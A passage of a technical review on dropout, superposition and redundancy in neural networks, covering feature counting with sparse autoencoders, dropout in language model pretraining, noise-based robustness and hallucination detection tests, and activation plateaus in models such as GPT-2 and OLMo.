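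To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then computed each direction's share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs, and from these shares the number of effective features,

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

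Higher dropout steadily reduced F, by up to 50%, and the drop was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, so the network drops its less useful features to make room. This fits the theory in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which features compete for limited capacity and the least important ones get none. Wide networks have spare neurons for the extra copies, which would explain why their F fell less.

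A layer can have more polysemantic neurons and less superposition at the same time, so this result is compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's expectation that dropout produces more polysemantic neurons. In the six-neuron example, a network trained without dropout might represent six features with one neuron each, so F is 6 (if all features are equally active) and no neuron is polysemantic. With dropout, the neurons might represent three features as a, b, c, a + b, b + c and a + c. Half of the neurons are then polysemantic, but F is only 3. An SAE can represent each feature as one direction regardless of how many neurons it involves, so spreading a feature over more neurons need not increase F.

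In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. They define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons, because rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes makes neurons polysemantic without creating superposition.

The two results are therefore compatible, but the parity experiment doesn't establish that copies of other features replaced the lost ones. Accuracy fell along with F. A network that ignores even one of the four bits can only guess the parity, and a network that has failed to learn part of the task would also have fewer features. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing networks with equal accuracy and then deleting neurons to see how many each feature can lose. Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary.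 In their other experiments, adversarial training sometimes raised F, so the drop isn't a general effect of training for robustness.

Training noise can also produce polysemantic neurons without any redundancy. Lecomte and colleagues show this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using networks with more than enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random starting weights happen to align some neurons with two unrelated features, and training then strengthens the overlap. They found that both neural noise and regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) can cause this.

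Such accidents should be fairly common. If each of 256 features starts out best aligned with a random one of 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs of features will share a neuron. Training may later separate some of them, but there is little pressure to separate two features that rarely occur together. Such a neuron can be the only place where either feature is stored, in which case dropping it removes both. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be a point of weakness and is not in itself a sign of redundancy.

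### Language models with and without dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, ran the closest thing to a controlled test in language models. They trained every model from scratch for a single epoch (one pass through the training text). They used dropout rates of 0 and 0.1 for BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words. For Pythia, which predicts the next token, they used rates of 0 and 0.3 and trained versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They also tried "early dropout", which stays on for the first 35% of training and then switches off.

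The models without dropout did best on every measure. They had lower loss, meaning they predicted unseen text better. The Pythia models without dropout also scored higher on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the BERT models on two tasks, using dropout for all of them. The versions pretrained without dropout were better at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Early dropout was also worse than none. In a separate comparison of rates at 1.4 billion parameters, averaged over three runs, a rate of 0.15 harmed the model less than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly than without dropout.

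These losses fit the capacity argument, in which dropout makes a model use part of its capacity for redundancy. But dropout also makes the training signal noisier, which could slow learning without changing how the model stores information. Liu and colleagues apparently used the same optimiser settings at every dropout rate, so tuning those settings for dropout might remove some of the gap.

### Does dropout create several copies of a fact?

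Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts in the BERT models, reasoning that a fact stored in one place should be easier to edit. They used a dataset with several phrasings of each relation, such as "X is the capital of Y". They swapped the objects so that each subject had the wrong one, then trained the edits on some phrasings and tested them on others.

The experiment compared two editing methods. MEND trains a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's MLP weights. ReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns a change to the activations, here at the first and last tokens in four layers. With enough training, the model without dropout was slightly but significantly easier to edit with MEND (p < 0.0001, over five seeds). There was no significant difference with ReFT.

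Their explanation is that dropout makes the model store "multiple independent copies of facts", and that editing fails when it misses some of them. They put this forward as a hypothesis, and they did not look for the copies. The MEND result fits it, but so do several other accounts:

- The model without dropout was better at predicting text, and a better model may simply be easier to edit.
- Dropout may spread each fact over more neurons without duplicating it. An edit would then have to change more weights, with more risk of disturbing other facts.
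- The model may store a fact separately for different phrasings. Liu and colleagues consider this possibility themselves. An edit learned on some phrasings would then fail on others, but the copies would not be backups, because losing one would still damage the answers to its own phrasings.

Copies would also not necessarily make MEND fail. The gradient for a new answer passes through every part of the model that contributes to the old one, so in principle it contains information about all the copies at once. The ReFT result is also inconclusive. One of ReFT's four edits was at layer 11 of a 12-layer model, late enough to overwrite an answer after any copies had been combined, so ReFT could work equally well with one copy or ten.

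A more direct test would be to remove the neurons that contribute most to a fact, a few at a time, and count how many each model can lose before it gets the fact wrong in every phrasing. If dropout creates backups, the model trained with dropout should tolerate more deletions than one trained without it, even if both have the same loss. Liu and colleagues decided against methods that try to locate facts inside the network because earlier work had found them unreliable and sensitive to the input. They released their models, so others can run this test.

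### From a rate of one half to none

Hinton and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 in 2012. The first transformer, in 2017, used 0.1 in its standard version and 0.3 in a larger one, and BERT, GPT-2 and Google's T5 all used 0.1. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3 and Meta's OPT kept the settings of the 2017 transformer, while Google's PaLM used dropout only in fine-tuning. The papers on Meta's LLaMA and similar models don't mention dropout, so the developers probably didn't use it.

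Large models are usually trained without dropout because it is meant to prevent overfitting, and a model that reads each text only once has little chance to overfit. That reason is getting weaker, since developers have run out of high-quality public text and now have to train on the same data for several epochs, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for the resulting overfitting. Dropout may therefore return in large models, and a tester can't assume that a recent model was trained without it.

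Elhoushi and colleagues argue for bringing back layer dropout, a coarser kind that skips whole layers at random for each training sequence. They ran more than 2,400 training experiments on models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The harm from layer dropout depended a good deal on how they applied it. In an early comparison at a rate of 0.1, it raised the loss by about 3% in models of 271 and 503 million parameters. But when they made the rate increase with depth and decrease over the course of training, the models reached a similar or lower loss with up to 25% less computation.

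The models also performed better with layers missing. The average dropout rate in training predicted how well a model performed when Elhoushi and colleagues later skipped some of its layers or stopped the computation early, with no further training. This is good evidence that noise in training causes robustness to the same kind of disturbance. It is weaker evidence about redundancy, because a model could tolerate a missing layer if other layers repeat its work or if each layer does less.

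### Testing a model that never saw dropout

These experiments affect how to interpret a dropout test on a trained model. Training with dropout directly rewards a model for working under that noise. Wei and colleagues derived a formula showing that dropout penalises the same sensitivity that the test later measures, and making copies is only one way to reduce that sensitivity. If BERT tolerates dropout at 0.1, this mainly shows that its training worked.

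Tolerance is more surprising in a model trained without dropout, because its training did not directly reward tolerance. Any of the possible causes from the previous section could still explain it, including confident predictions and unused directions. Redundancy is also possible, since models trained without dropout can show self-repair, in which later parts of the network partly compensate for a deleted part.

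Fragility in such a model is hard to interpret as well. Dropout produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, and those layers may fail even if the information they need is still there. Suppose ten neurons each have the value v, and a later block checks that their sum is close to 10v. Dropout at 0.1 will usually leave eight, nine or all ten of them, and after rescaling their sum will usually be off by 10% or so. A block trained with dropout would learn to tolerate this error, but one trained without it might treat the sum as a different signal, even though any surviving neuron is enough to recover v.

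Released models are also hard to compare. Two models may respond differently to noise because they store information differently or because only one was trained with dropout, and developers often don't report whether they used it. Dropout during fine-tuning matters too, since PaLM used it only at that stage. Pairs of models that differ only in dropout, like those of Liu and colleagues, avoid this problem, but their losses still differ. The model without dropout may also be more confident, which could lower its KL divergence and make it look more robust than the model trained with dropout. A fair comparison would use checkpoints with similar loss and prompts on which the two models are about equally confident.

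## Accuracy tests with dropout switched on after training

Training experiments take a lot of compute because they need at least two versions of the same network. A test that takes less compute is to switch dropout on in one trained network and count how many questions it still answers correctly. The procedure comes from research on uncertainty, where a large response to dropout is useful information rather than a sign of weakness.

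### Monte Carlo dropout and its original purpose

A network can give an answer 99% probability even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, so its output probabilities are a poor guide to how far to trust it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo (MC) dropout as an inexpensive way to estimate this uncertainty:

1. Train the network with dropout as usual.
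2. Leave dropout on and run the same input T times, choosing new entries to zero each time.
3. Use the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

If the output is a single number and pass t gives yₜ, the prediction is the average ȳ, and its variance is about

1/τ + (1/T) · Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)².

The first term represents noise in the data, and the second represents uncertainty about the network's weights.

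The justification is Bayesian. Ideally, a prediction would average over all the weight settings that are plausible given the training data. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing its outgoing weights, so each pass with dropout runs a slightly different network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights makes this collection of networks approximate the plausible ones. But the approximation can be poor. According to *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the choice of architecture or dropout rate can make the uncertainty estimates too large or too small.

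Gal and Ghahramani trained an image network to recognise handwritten digits, with dropout at 0.5 before its last layer. They then ran it 100 times on each of 12 increasingly rotated pictures of a 1. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the pictures in the middle of the sequence, the probability of the predicted digit varied widely between passes, although it could be close to 100% in a single pass.

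With language models, researchers often measure how much the passes differ. The BALD score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities (how evenly they are spread over the possible answers) minus the average entropy of the single passes. If half the passes give "yes" 100% and the other half give "no" 100%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If every pass gives 50% to each answer, the score is zero, because the passes are identical. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use this score when training a small model to imitate a larger one. They skip training batches on which the larger model is unusually uncertain and the small one isn't.

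Researchers can use the same runs to estimate uncertainty or to test representations. An uncertainty estimate is useful only if the outputs vary, and they should vary most on inputs the model gets wrong. Someone testing representations treats variation as damage and compares models or parts of a model instead of inputs. The Bayesian argument applies only to networks trained with dropout, which many recent language models were not.

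### Nineteen models with dropout on

The broadest test of this kind is by Caiado and Hahsler, who used 14 encoder models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and five decoder models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The models had between about 4 million and 355 million parameters. Caiado and Hahsler turned two existing datasets into true-or-false items:

- For "memory", they took questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with the answer to a different question.
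- For "reasoning", they took everyday scenes from HellaSwag and paired each one once with its correct continuation and once with a wrong one.

They made 500 items of each type, fine-tuned the models on 800 of the 1,000 items and kept 200 for testing. They then ran each model 100 times in each of five dropout settings. At a rate of 0.1 for both kinds of block, accuracy fell in 10 of the 19 models. The largest fall was in a version of RoBERTa already trained on SQuAD questions, from 73.5% to 49.7%. ALBERT fell from 64.0% to 48.9%, and DeBERTa-v3-base from 80.0% to 70.0%. These are the averages over all 19 models:

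| Attention rate / feed-forward rate | "Memory" accuracy | "Reasoning" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

The strongest dropout lowered memory accuracy by 27 percentage points and reasoning accuracy by only one. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that recalling a fact depends on precise activations, while reasoning uses "distributed, redundant representations" that survive heavy dropout. They acknowledge that they observed only the answers and don't know what happened inside the models.

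### Why the reasoning result isn't evidence of redundancy

Half of the items are true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On memory, the models averaged 80.4% without dropout and 53.3% with it. On reasoning, they averaged 50.8% without dropout and fell to chance with it. The table therefore shows that dropout destroys most of the models' memory ability, but it can't show how dropout affects reasoning, because the models scored close to chance on it even without dropout.

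One model, DeBERTa-v3-small, learned something about the reasoning task. It scored 66.9% at a dropout rate of 0.1, while the other 18 models averaged about 48%. Its reasoning accuracy at a rate of 0.6 would properly test the hypothesis, but the paper reports only averages over all the models at that rate.

The memory items may not measure memory well either. Each false answer belongs to a different question, so some will be the wrong type, such as a date for a "who" question. A model can reject those without knowing the fact. Dropout may have damaged the model's ability to match answer types to questions as well as its recall of facts.

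The comparison between attention and feed-forward blocks has a similar problem. Judging by the setting names in the paper, the attention rate applies to the attention weights. The other main dropout rate in the standard BERT software applies to the input vectors and the outputs of both kinds of block, so the "feed-forward" setting probably disturbed much more than the feed-forward blocks. This could be why it did more harm.

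### Why a stable score isn't evidence of robustness

In standard software, each test item gets its own random choice of zeroed entries, so the items vary independently. If a model answers item i correctly in a fraction qᵢ of its runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy over n items, which Caiado and Hahsler use as their main indicator of robustness, is

√(Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / n.

An item adds nothing to the standard deviation of accuracy if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, so a model that always gives the same answer looks perfectly stable. RoBERTa-SQuAD2 had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points and ALBERT 3.4, with both averaging close to 50% accuracy. Random guessing would give 3.5, nearly the same as these seemingly moderate values.

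GPT-Neo had a standard deviation of 0.000 with dropout on. For the figure to round to 0.000, at most about one of its 20,000 answers can have changed, unless changes cancelled out. Caiado and Hahsler take this to mean that dropout rarely altered its predictions. However, they don't report its accuracy, so it may have given the same answer to every item. Dropout may also never have been active, since switching a model to training mode doesn't activate dropout if its dropout rates are zero.

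Sengupta and colleagues set the attention dropout rate to 0.1 in GPT2-XL and Meta's OPT-2.7B, then ran each model three times on 500 texts. The BALD score was above zero for every text, and the probability of the top token changed by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. If the same check on GPT-Neo showed similar changes in its probabilities while its answers stayed the same, dropout was on. Counting how often it answered "true" would then show whether it was giving a constant answer.

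The paper also has several internal inconsistencies:

- The abstract refers to 1,000 test samples, but the methods section describes 200. With 100 reasoning items, the sampling error for one model's accuracy is about five points.
- The abstract gives losses of 27 points on memory and one on reasoning, while the conclusion gives 8.7 and 2.3.
- ALBERT's accuracy varied by 1.3 points between runs even with dropout supposedly off. It may have had a separate dropout layer, for instance in its classifier, that the two rates didn't control.
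- The overall accuracy is the average of the memory and reasoning accuracies, so its standard deviation can't be less than half the difference between theirs. For DeBERTa-v3-small these were 1.39 and 5.27 points, which makes the minimum 1.94, but the paper gives 1.61.

The average effect of mild dropout is also odd. At a rate of 0.1, average accuracy across the 19 models fell only from 65.6% to 64.2%. The five largest losses add up to more than the net loss across all the models, so the other 14 must have gained about 2.4 points each on average. The paper doesn't clearly rule out that Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned the models separately for each setting. If they did, chance differences between fine-tuning runs could explain the gains and perhaps some of the collapses.

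Caiado and Hahsler's test also doesn't fully support their advice against MC dropout for specialised models. Gal and Ghahramani average the passes before making a prediction, but Caiado and Hahsler score each pass separately. If a model answers each item correctly in 70% of its passes, its average score is 70%, but a majority vote over 100 passes would be right almost every time.

### Detecting questions outside a model's field

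Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use resistance to dropout to detect questions that a specialised model wasn't trained for. They assume that a model stores familiar concepts more redundantly than unfamiliar ones, and cite Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument in support. They define *dropout tolerance* as the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons whose removal changes the model's response.

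Despite the name, their method doesn't remove neurons at random. It ranks a layer's neurons by their activity at the last token of the response, removes the most active in steps of five, and stops when another language model judges that the meaning of the response has changed. It removes at most 30 neurons, less than 1% of a layer. The score is one minus the tolerance, so a fragile response gets a high score. The method then compares the score with those of n familiar questions:

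p-value = (number of familiar questions with a score at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).

If four of 99 familiar questions score at least as high as a new question, the new question's p-value is 0.05. The detector calculates a p-value this way in layers 7, 15 and 22, then doubles the average of the three. If it flags a question only when the result is below 0.05, it should raise false alarms on at most 5% of familiar questions, provided that new familiar questions resemble the 99.

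Gupta and colleagues tested EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, a model for mental health, on questions from other medical fields. They measured AUROC, the probability that the method rates an unfamiliar question as more suspicious than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. On two sets of unfamiliar questions, the full method reached 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA.

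The raw tolerance scores, which are more relevant to how the models store information, did much worse. Their single-layer AUROC was 0.48 to 0.58 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.69 to 0.73 for MentaLLaMA. Converting EYE-LLaMA's layer 7 scores to p-values raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 on the same questions. This is puzzling because AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, which the conversion should leave nearly unchanged. The improvement may come from how the detector treats responses that never changed.

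Tolerance also depends on the question's format. Of the questions whose responses changed after at most 10 removals, 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30. One of the two unfamiliar sets is entirely multiple-choice, so the detector may partly be detecting the format. Format can't explain everything, since the detector also worked on the other set, which has only open questions. But a model that is more confident in its own field would also need more removals before its answer changed, even if it had no extra redundancy.

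Removing neurons gives better evidence of fragility. In EYE-LLaMA, removing up to 30 neurons from layer 7 changed 91% of the responses to *familiar* questions, compared with 74% for layer 15 and 56% for layer 22.

### Detecting wrong answers with added noise

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, make the weaker assumption that if a model has learned an answer, small changes to its activations should rarely alter that answer. They add random numbers between 0 and a small maximum to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers. The model answers each question ten times, with new noise each time and some of the usual randomness in choosing tokens. They then compute the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all ten are identical and higher when they disagree more. They count the most common answer as a hallucination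 if it is wrong.

The experiments covered six models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CSQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). Noise improved the average AUROC for identifying wrong answers in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. It rose from 0.765 to 0.827 for Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, but barely rose from 0.820 for Phi-3-mini on trivia. Noise did not reduce accuracy in a test with Llama-2-7B on mathematics, where the model scored 23.6% without noise and 24.1% with it.

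The kind of noise mattered little. Noise centred on zero worked almost as well, and so did noise in the attention blocks. Using the same random vector in every disturbed layer worked better than drawing a new one for each (0.827 versus 0.802), probably because independent disturbances partly cancel when the residual stream adds them up.

These results are good evidence that correct answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones, but they don't show why. A correct answer may have several independent sources inside the model, or its logit may just be too far above the others for small noise to change the ranking, and the detector works equally well in both cases.

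### Dropout in larger models

Caiado and Hahsler leave open whether models with more than a billion parameters tolerate dropout better. In one test that bears on this question, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues dropped only 1% of the outputs of upper MLP layers, and accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With additive noise instead, accuracy was 70.8%. They suggest that dropout does more harm because it removes information completely. However, they don't report whether the two disturbances were the same size, and 1% dropout moves a vector by about a tenth of its length.

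Fornasiere and colleagues measured far higher dropout limits, 0.52 and 0.86, but they applied dropout to only one sentence and asked easy questions, so the results don't conflict. The difference shows that a tolerated dropout rate means little unless the task and the affected tokens are also specified.

The effect of dropout can depend heavily on which token it is applied to. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that randomly zeroing part of the vector at a single token, the one with a massive activation, lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one benchmark from 80% to 56%.

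Other experiments zero randomly chosen neurons throughout a model. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), removing 15% of GPT-2's neurons at random had little effect on how well it classified news articles, but removing fewer than 2% chosen for their joint activity could seriously impair its performance. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models of up to 72 billion parameters, including three of about 70 billion parameters in which removing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because the 72-billion-parameter model has about 1.1 billion neurons by their count, so 1,000 is about one in a million, while dropout at 0.1 would remove about 110 million.

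Qin and colleagues also searched for the neurons whose removal does the most damage. Removing three of them from the 72-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. (The abstract gives a rise of 20 orders of magnitude for a model of this size, but the results give that figure for Gemma-7B.) In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three of four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, while removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes all four at a given token only once in 10,000 times, so an average over 100 runs could easily miss this weakness.

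Some of these neurons may carry massive activations, which work as constants. Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons don't just hold unusually large values, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. But a massive activation would be just as large at any of those levels, so the check doesn't rule out massive activations.

### The same accuracy with different answers

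Suppose two models answer four true-or-false questions. Without dropout, both get questions 1, 2 and 3 right and question 4 wrong. A tester then runs each model four times with dropout on:

| Run | Questions model A gets right | Questions model B gets right | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 75% |

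Both models score 75% in every run, the same as without dropout, so both have a standard deviation of zero. But model A never changes an answer, while model B changes two of its four answers between any two runs. Comparing each answer with the one the model gave without dropout shows this difference, because model A's answers match 100% of the time and model B's match 62.5%.

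## How far an activation can be moved before the output changes

Researchers can move a single activation by increasing distances in a fixed direction and measure the output at each distance, instead of testing one or two dropout rates. These dose-response experiments show whether the activation is on a plateau, a region where moving it barely changes the output.

### Straight moves and rotations

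The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record one activation a, usually the residual stream at the last token in an early layer.
2. Choose a direction d and move a slightly along it.
3. Put the moved activation into the model in place of a, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output has changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger moves in the same direction, and plot the change in output against the size of the move.

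The simplest way to move an activation a is along a straight line, a + α·d, with α growing from zero. This changes the activation's length as well as its direction. If d is perpendicular to a and equally long, then at α = 1 the activation has turned by 45° and become 41% longer. Normalisation removes the extra length from the next block's input, but later blocks add their outputs to the longer vector and so turn it less. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, avoided straight lines for a related reason. Far along these lines, the layers of some models did little more than add a constant vector.

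A rotation keeps the length fixed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write it as

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, and d⊥ is the part of d that is perpendicular to a. At θ = 0° the activation is unchanged, at 90° nothing is left of its original direction, and at 180° it has become −a.

### Plateaus around real activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved activations in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. They expected real activations to sit on plateaus, where small moves barely affect the output, because theories of computation in superposition predict that a network corrects small errors. They took ten-token extracts of web text and changed the residual stream at the last token, just after the first layer. For comparison, they also started from artificial activations drawn from a normal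 distribution with the mean and covariance of the real ones. In both cases they moved towards other random points from that distribution.

Rotating real activations barely changed the KL divergence until about 40°, while rotations that started from random activations raised it immediately. A 40° rotation is large, since dropout at rate p gives a cosine of √(1−p) and would therefore need a rate of about 0.41 on the residual stream to rotate an activation that far. But this tolerance is for one token at one layer, and the same dropout rate in every layer would do much more damage.

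The random starting points serve as a control because KL divergence starts flat for any smooth network, so a flat start at real activations is remarkable only if other activations lack it. The control is imperfect because a random activation may not correspond to any token, and training gave the model no reason to behave sensibly there. The contrast could therefore come from erratic behaviour at the random points rather than special robustness at the real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the result may only mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The model may also be more confident at one kind of starting point than at the other, which would affect the KL divergence.

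### How KL divergence exaggerates a plateau

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence can produce a step-like curve even when no layers remain to correct a change to the activation. They moved the final activation in a straight line just before the output matrix, and the curve still started flat and then rose steeply.

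A model with two possible tokens shows why. Suppose a disturbance steadily moves the difference between token A's logit and token B's from 4 to −4. The KL divergence reaches only 2% of its final value a quarter of the way along and 16% halfway, so the second half of the move produces the other 84%.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore preferred to measure the straight-line distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations after the last layer. By this measure, the curve began as a sloping straight line and then rose more steeply. This is weaker than the theory's ideal error correction, in which a disturbance below the threshold has no effect. However, some slope is unavoidable in this measurement because the residual stream carries the original disturbance to the last layer unless some block cancels it.

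Real and random starting points still differ when the effect of a move is measured by distance after the last layer instead of KL divergence. Giglemiani and colleagues recorded how far they could move an activation before that distance passed 20, in a model whose early activations have a typical length of about 56. They could move real activations farther than random ones. KL divergence may exaggerate how flat the plateaus are in GPT-2, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between real and random activations.

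### Stable regions between real activations

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved one real activation towards another, so that both ends of the path were familiar to the model. If A and B are the activations of two prompts at the last token after the first layer, the moved activation is

A + α(B − A),

with α going from 0 to 1 in small steps. They inserted it into the run on the first prompt and measured d(α), the distance between the final activation and its undisturbed value. They then divided by d(1), so that every curve runs from 0 to 1. If the output changed at a steady rate, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. If A and B each lay in a separate region of low sensitivity, it would be nearly flat at both ends with a jump in between.

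They ran this on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books, using Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The median curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became more step-like during training. The curve was also sharper in larger models, and it continued to sharpen in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo after levelling off in the smaller one. Giglemiani and colleagues saw similar jumps in GPT-2 Small. The steepest point was usually between 30% and 70% of the way to the second activation, and on average at 52%.

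Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. The median curve could sharpen because the model forms more regions or because the boundaries between existing ones get steeper. To investigate, they mapped the outputs of OLMo-7B over planes through three real activations. Early in training, the output changed smoothly across these planes. Later, distinct regions appeared and their boundaries sharpened, and in a few maps existing regions seemed to split.

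Stable regions are much larger than the regions in which the network behaves linearly. In Qwen2-0.5B, moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of the values that switch neurons on and off in the last MLP changed sign. A single stable region can therefore include activations for which different neurons are active.

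### Do the regions follow meaning?

Janiak and colleagues think the regions correspond to differences in meaning. They compared three pairs of similar prompts with three pairs of dissimilar ones. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, the path from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave an almost straight curve, which they interpret as both prompts being in one region. The path from "the street was very" to "the street was in" gave a sharp step. The contrast was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, possibly because those models distinguish even similar prompts.

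The larger sample suggests that, after only one layer, the regions may follow the identity of the last token at least as much as meaning. Pairs whose curve never got steeper than 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. The two texts in a pair with the same last token otherwise had little in common. One such pair was a Bible verse and a scrap of a novel that both ended in "the". At this depth, an activation probably still reflects its own token more than the surrounding text. The earlier tokens in the run all come from the first prompt, so the experiment also comes close to swapping a single token.

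Finlayson and colleagues have better evidence from deeper in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged layer 16 activations separately over English and Chinese Wikipedia pages, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. When they rotated English activations along it, they found two regions of low sensitivity separated by a ridge of higher sensitivity. The model's top token was usually English in one region and Chinese in the other.

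Adding a fixed multiple of the direction often makes the model continue in Chinese. They then used the regions to predict that this would work better if the multiple were adjusted so that each activation landed at the least sensitive point of the Chinese region. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the best fixed multiple made 74.8% of the top tokens Chinese and left 8.2% in other languages. Adjusting the multiple changed these shares to 77.9% and 6.6%. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. The gain is modest, but it shows that the regions help to predict what the model will do.

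### Activations assembled from SAE directions

If the network corrects each feature separately, a plateau should surround any activation that is a plausible sum of a few features, even if no text produces it. Heimersheim and Mendel proposed testing this with SAE directions, and Giglemiani and colleagues did so in GPT-2 Small. The SAE decomposed a typical activation into about 21 directions, and the strongest made up about half of the total strength.

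Two main methods produced the artificial activations. The simpler one replaced each active direction with another that is active about equally often, at the original strength. The other also imitated the geometry of the original activation, by choosing replacements that had the same angles to the strongest direction as the directions they replaced.

Real activations had the widest plateaus. Activations built with matching angles had plateaus about as small as those of random activations, and activations built with the simpler method had even smaller ones. The SAE's imperfect description of activations doesn't explain this, because the plateaus remained when Giglemiani and colleagues replaced real activations with their SAE reconstructions. A sum of SAE directions can therefore have a plateau, but only if the directions are combined in the right way.

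This is a problem for the idea that the network cleans up each feature independently, at least if SAE directions are the features it uses. Real texts produce some combinations of features often and others never. An artificial activation might combine the features "this token is a date" and "this token is a verb ending", and later layers may have no stable way to process that combination.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Giglemiani and colleagues used steps of fixed length. The active directions in real activations tend to point in similar ways, with an average cosine of about 0.29. If the directions that replaced them in the artificial activations were less similar to one another, their sum would be shorter, and each step would rotate it by a larger angle. The artificial activations would then leave their plateaus sooner even if those plateaus were as wide in degrees as the real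 ones, a problem that using rotations instead of fixed-length steps would have avoided.

### Plateaus form in the MLP blocks

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the part of the network that produces plateaus. They gave the 36-layer GPT-2 Large prompts that differed only in the last token, rotated the activation of one prompt towards that of the other, and recorded the effect at every later layer. Their results are a starting point for Nonaka (2026).

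The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer slightly flattening the ends of the curve and steepening the middle. When Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the number of layers between disturbance and measurement fixed, they found plateaus wherever in the network they started the disturbance, though early layers sharpened them more than late ones. A weak effect in each layer is enough to explain the plateaus. Suppose a layer takes an activation that is a fraction t of the way from A to B and moves it to 3t² − 2t³. One such layer moves 0.3 only to 0.22, which is too small a change to create a plateau. After four layers, 0.3 becomes 0.005, 0.7 becomes 0.995, and the slope at the midpoint rises from 1 to 5.

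To find out which blocks cause the sharpening, they froze one kind at a time, replacing each block's output at every step of the rotation with its average over all the steps so that it no longer responded to the disturbance. Freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention blocks made little difference. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect in newer models mainly to the MLPs.

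However, attention has less opportunity to contribute in this set-up. In these models a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a disturbance at the last token can't alter any other token's vector and can change only how the last token attends to the others and to itself. Attention might play a larger role if the disturbance were in the middle of a long text.

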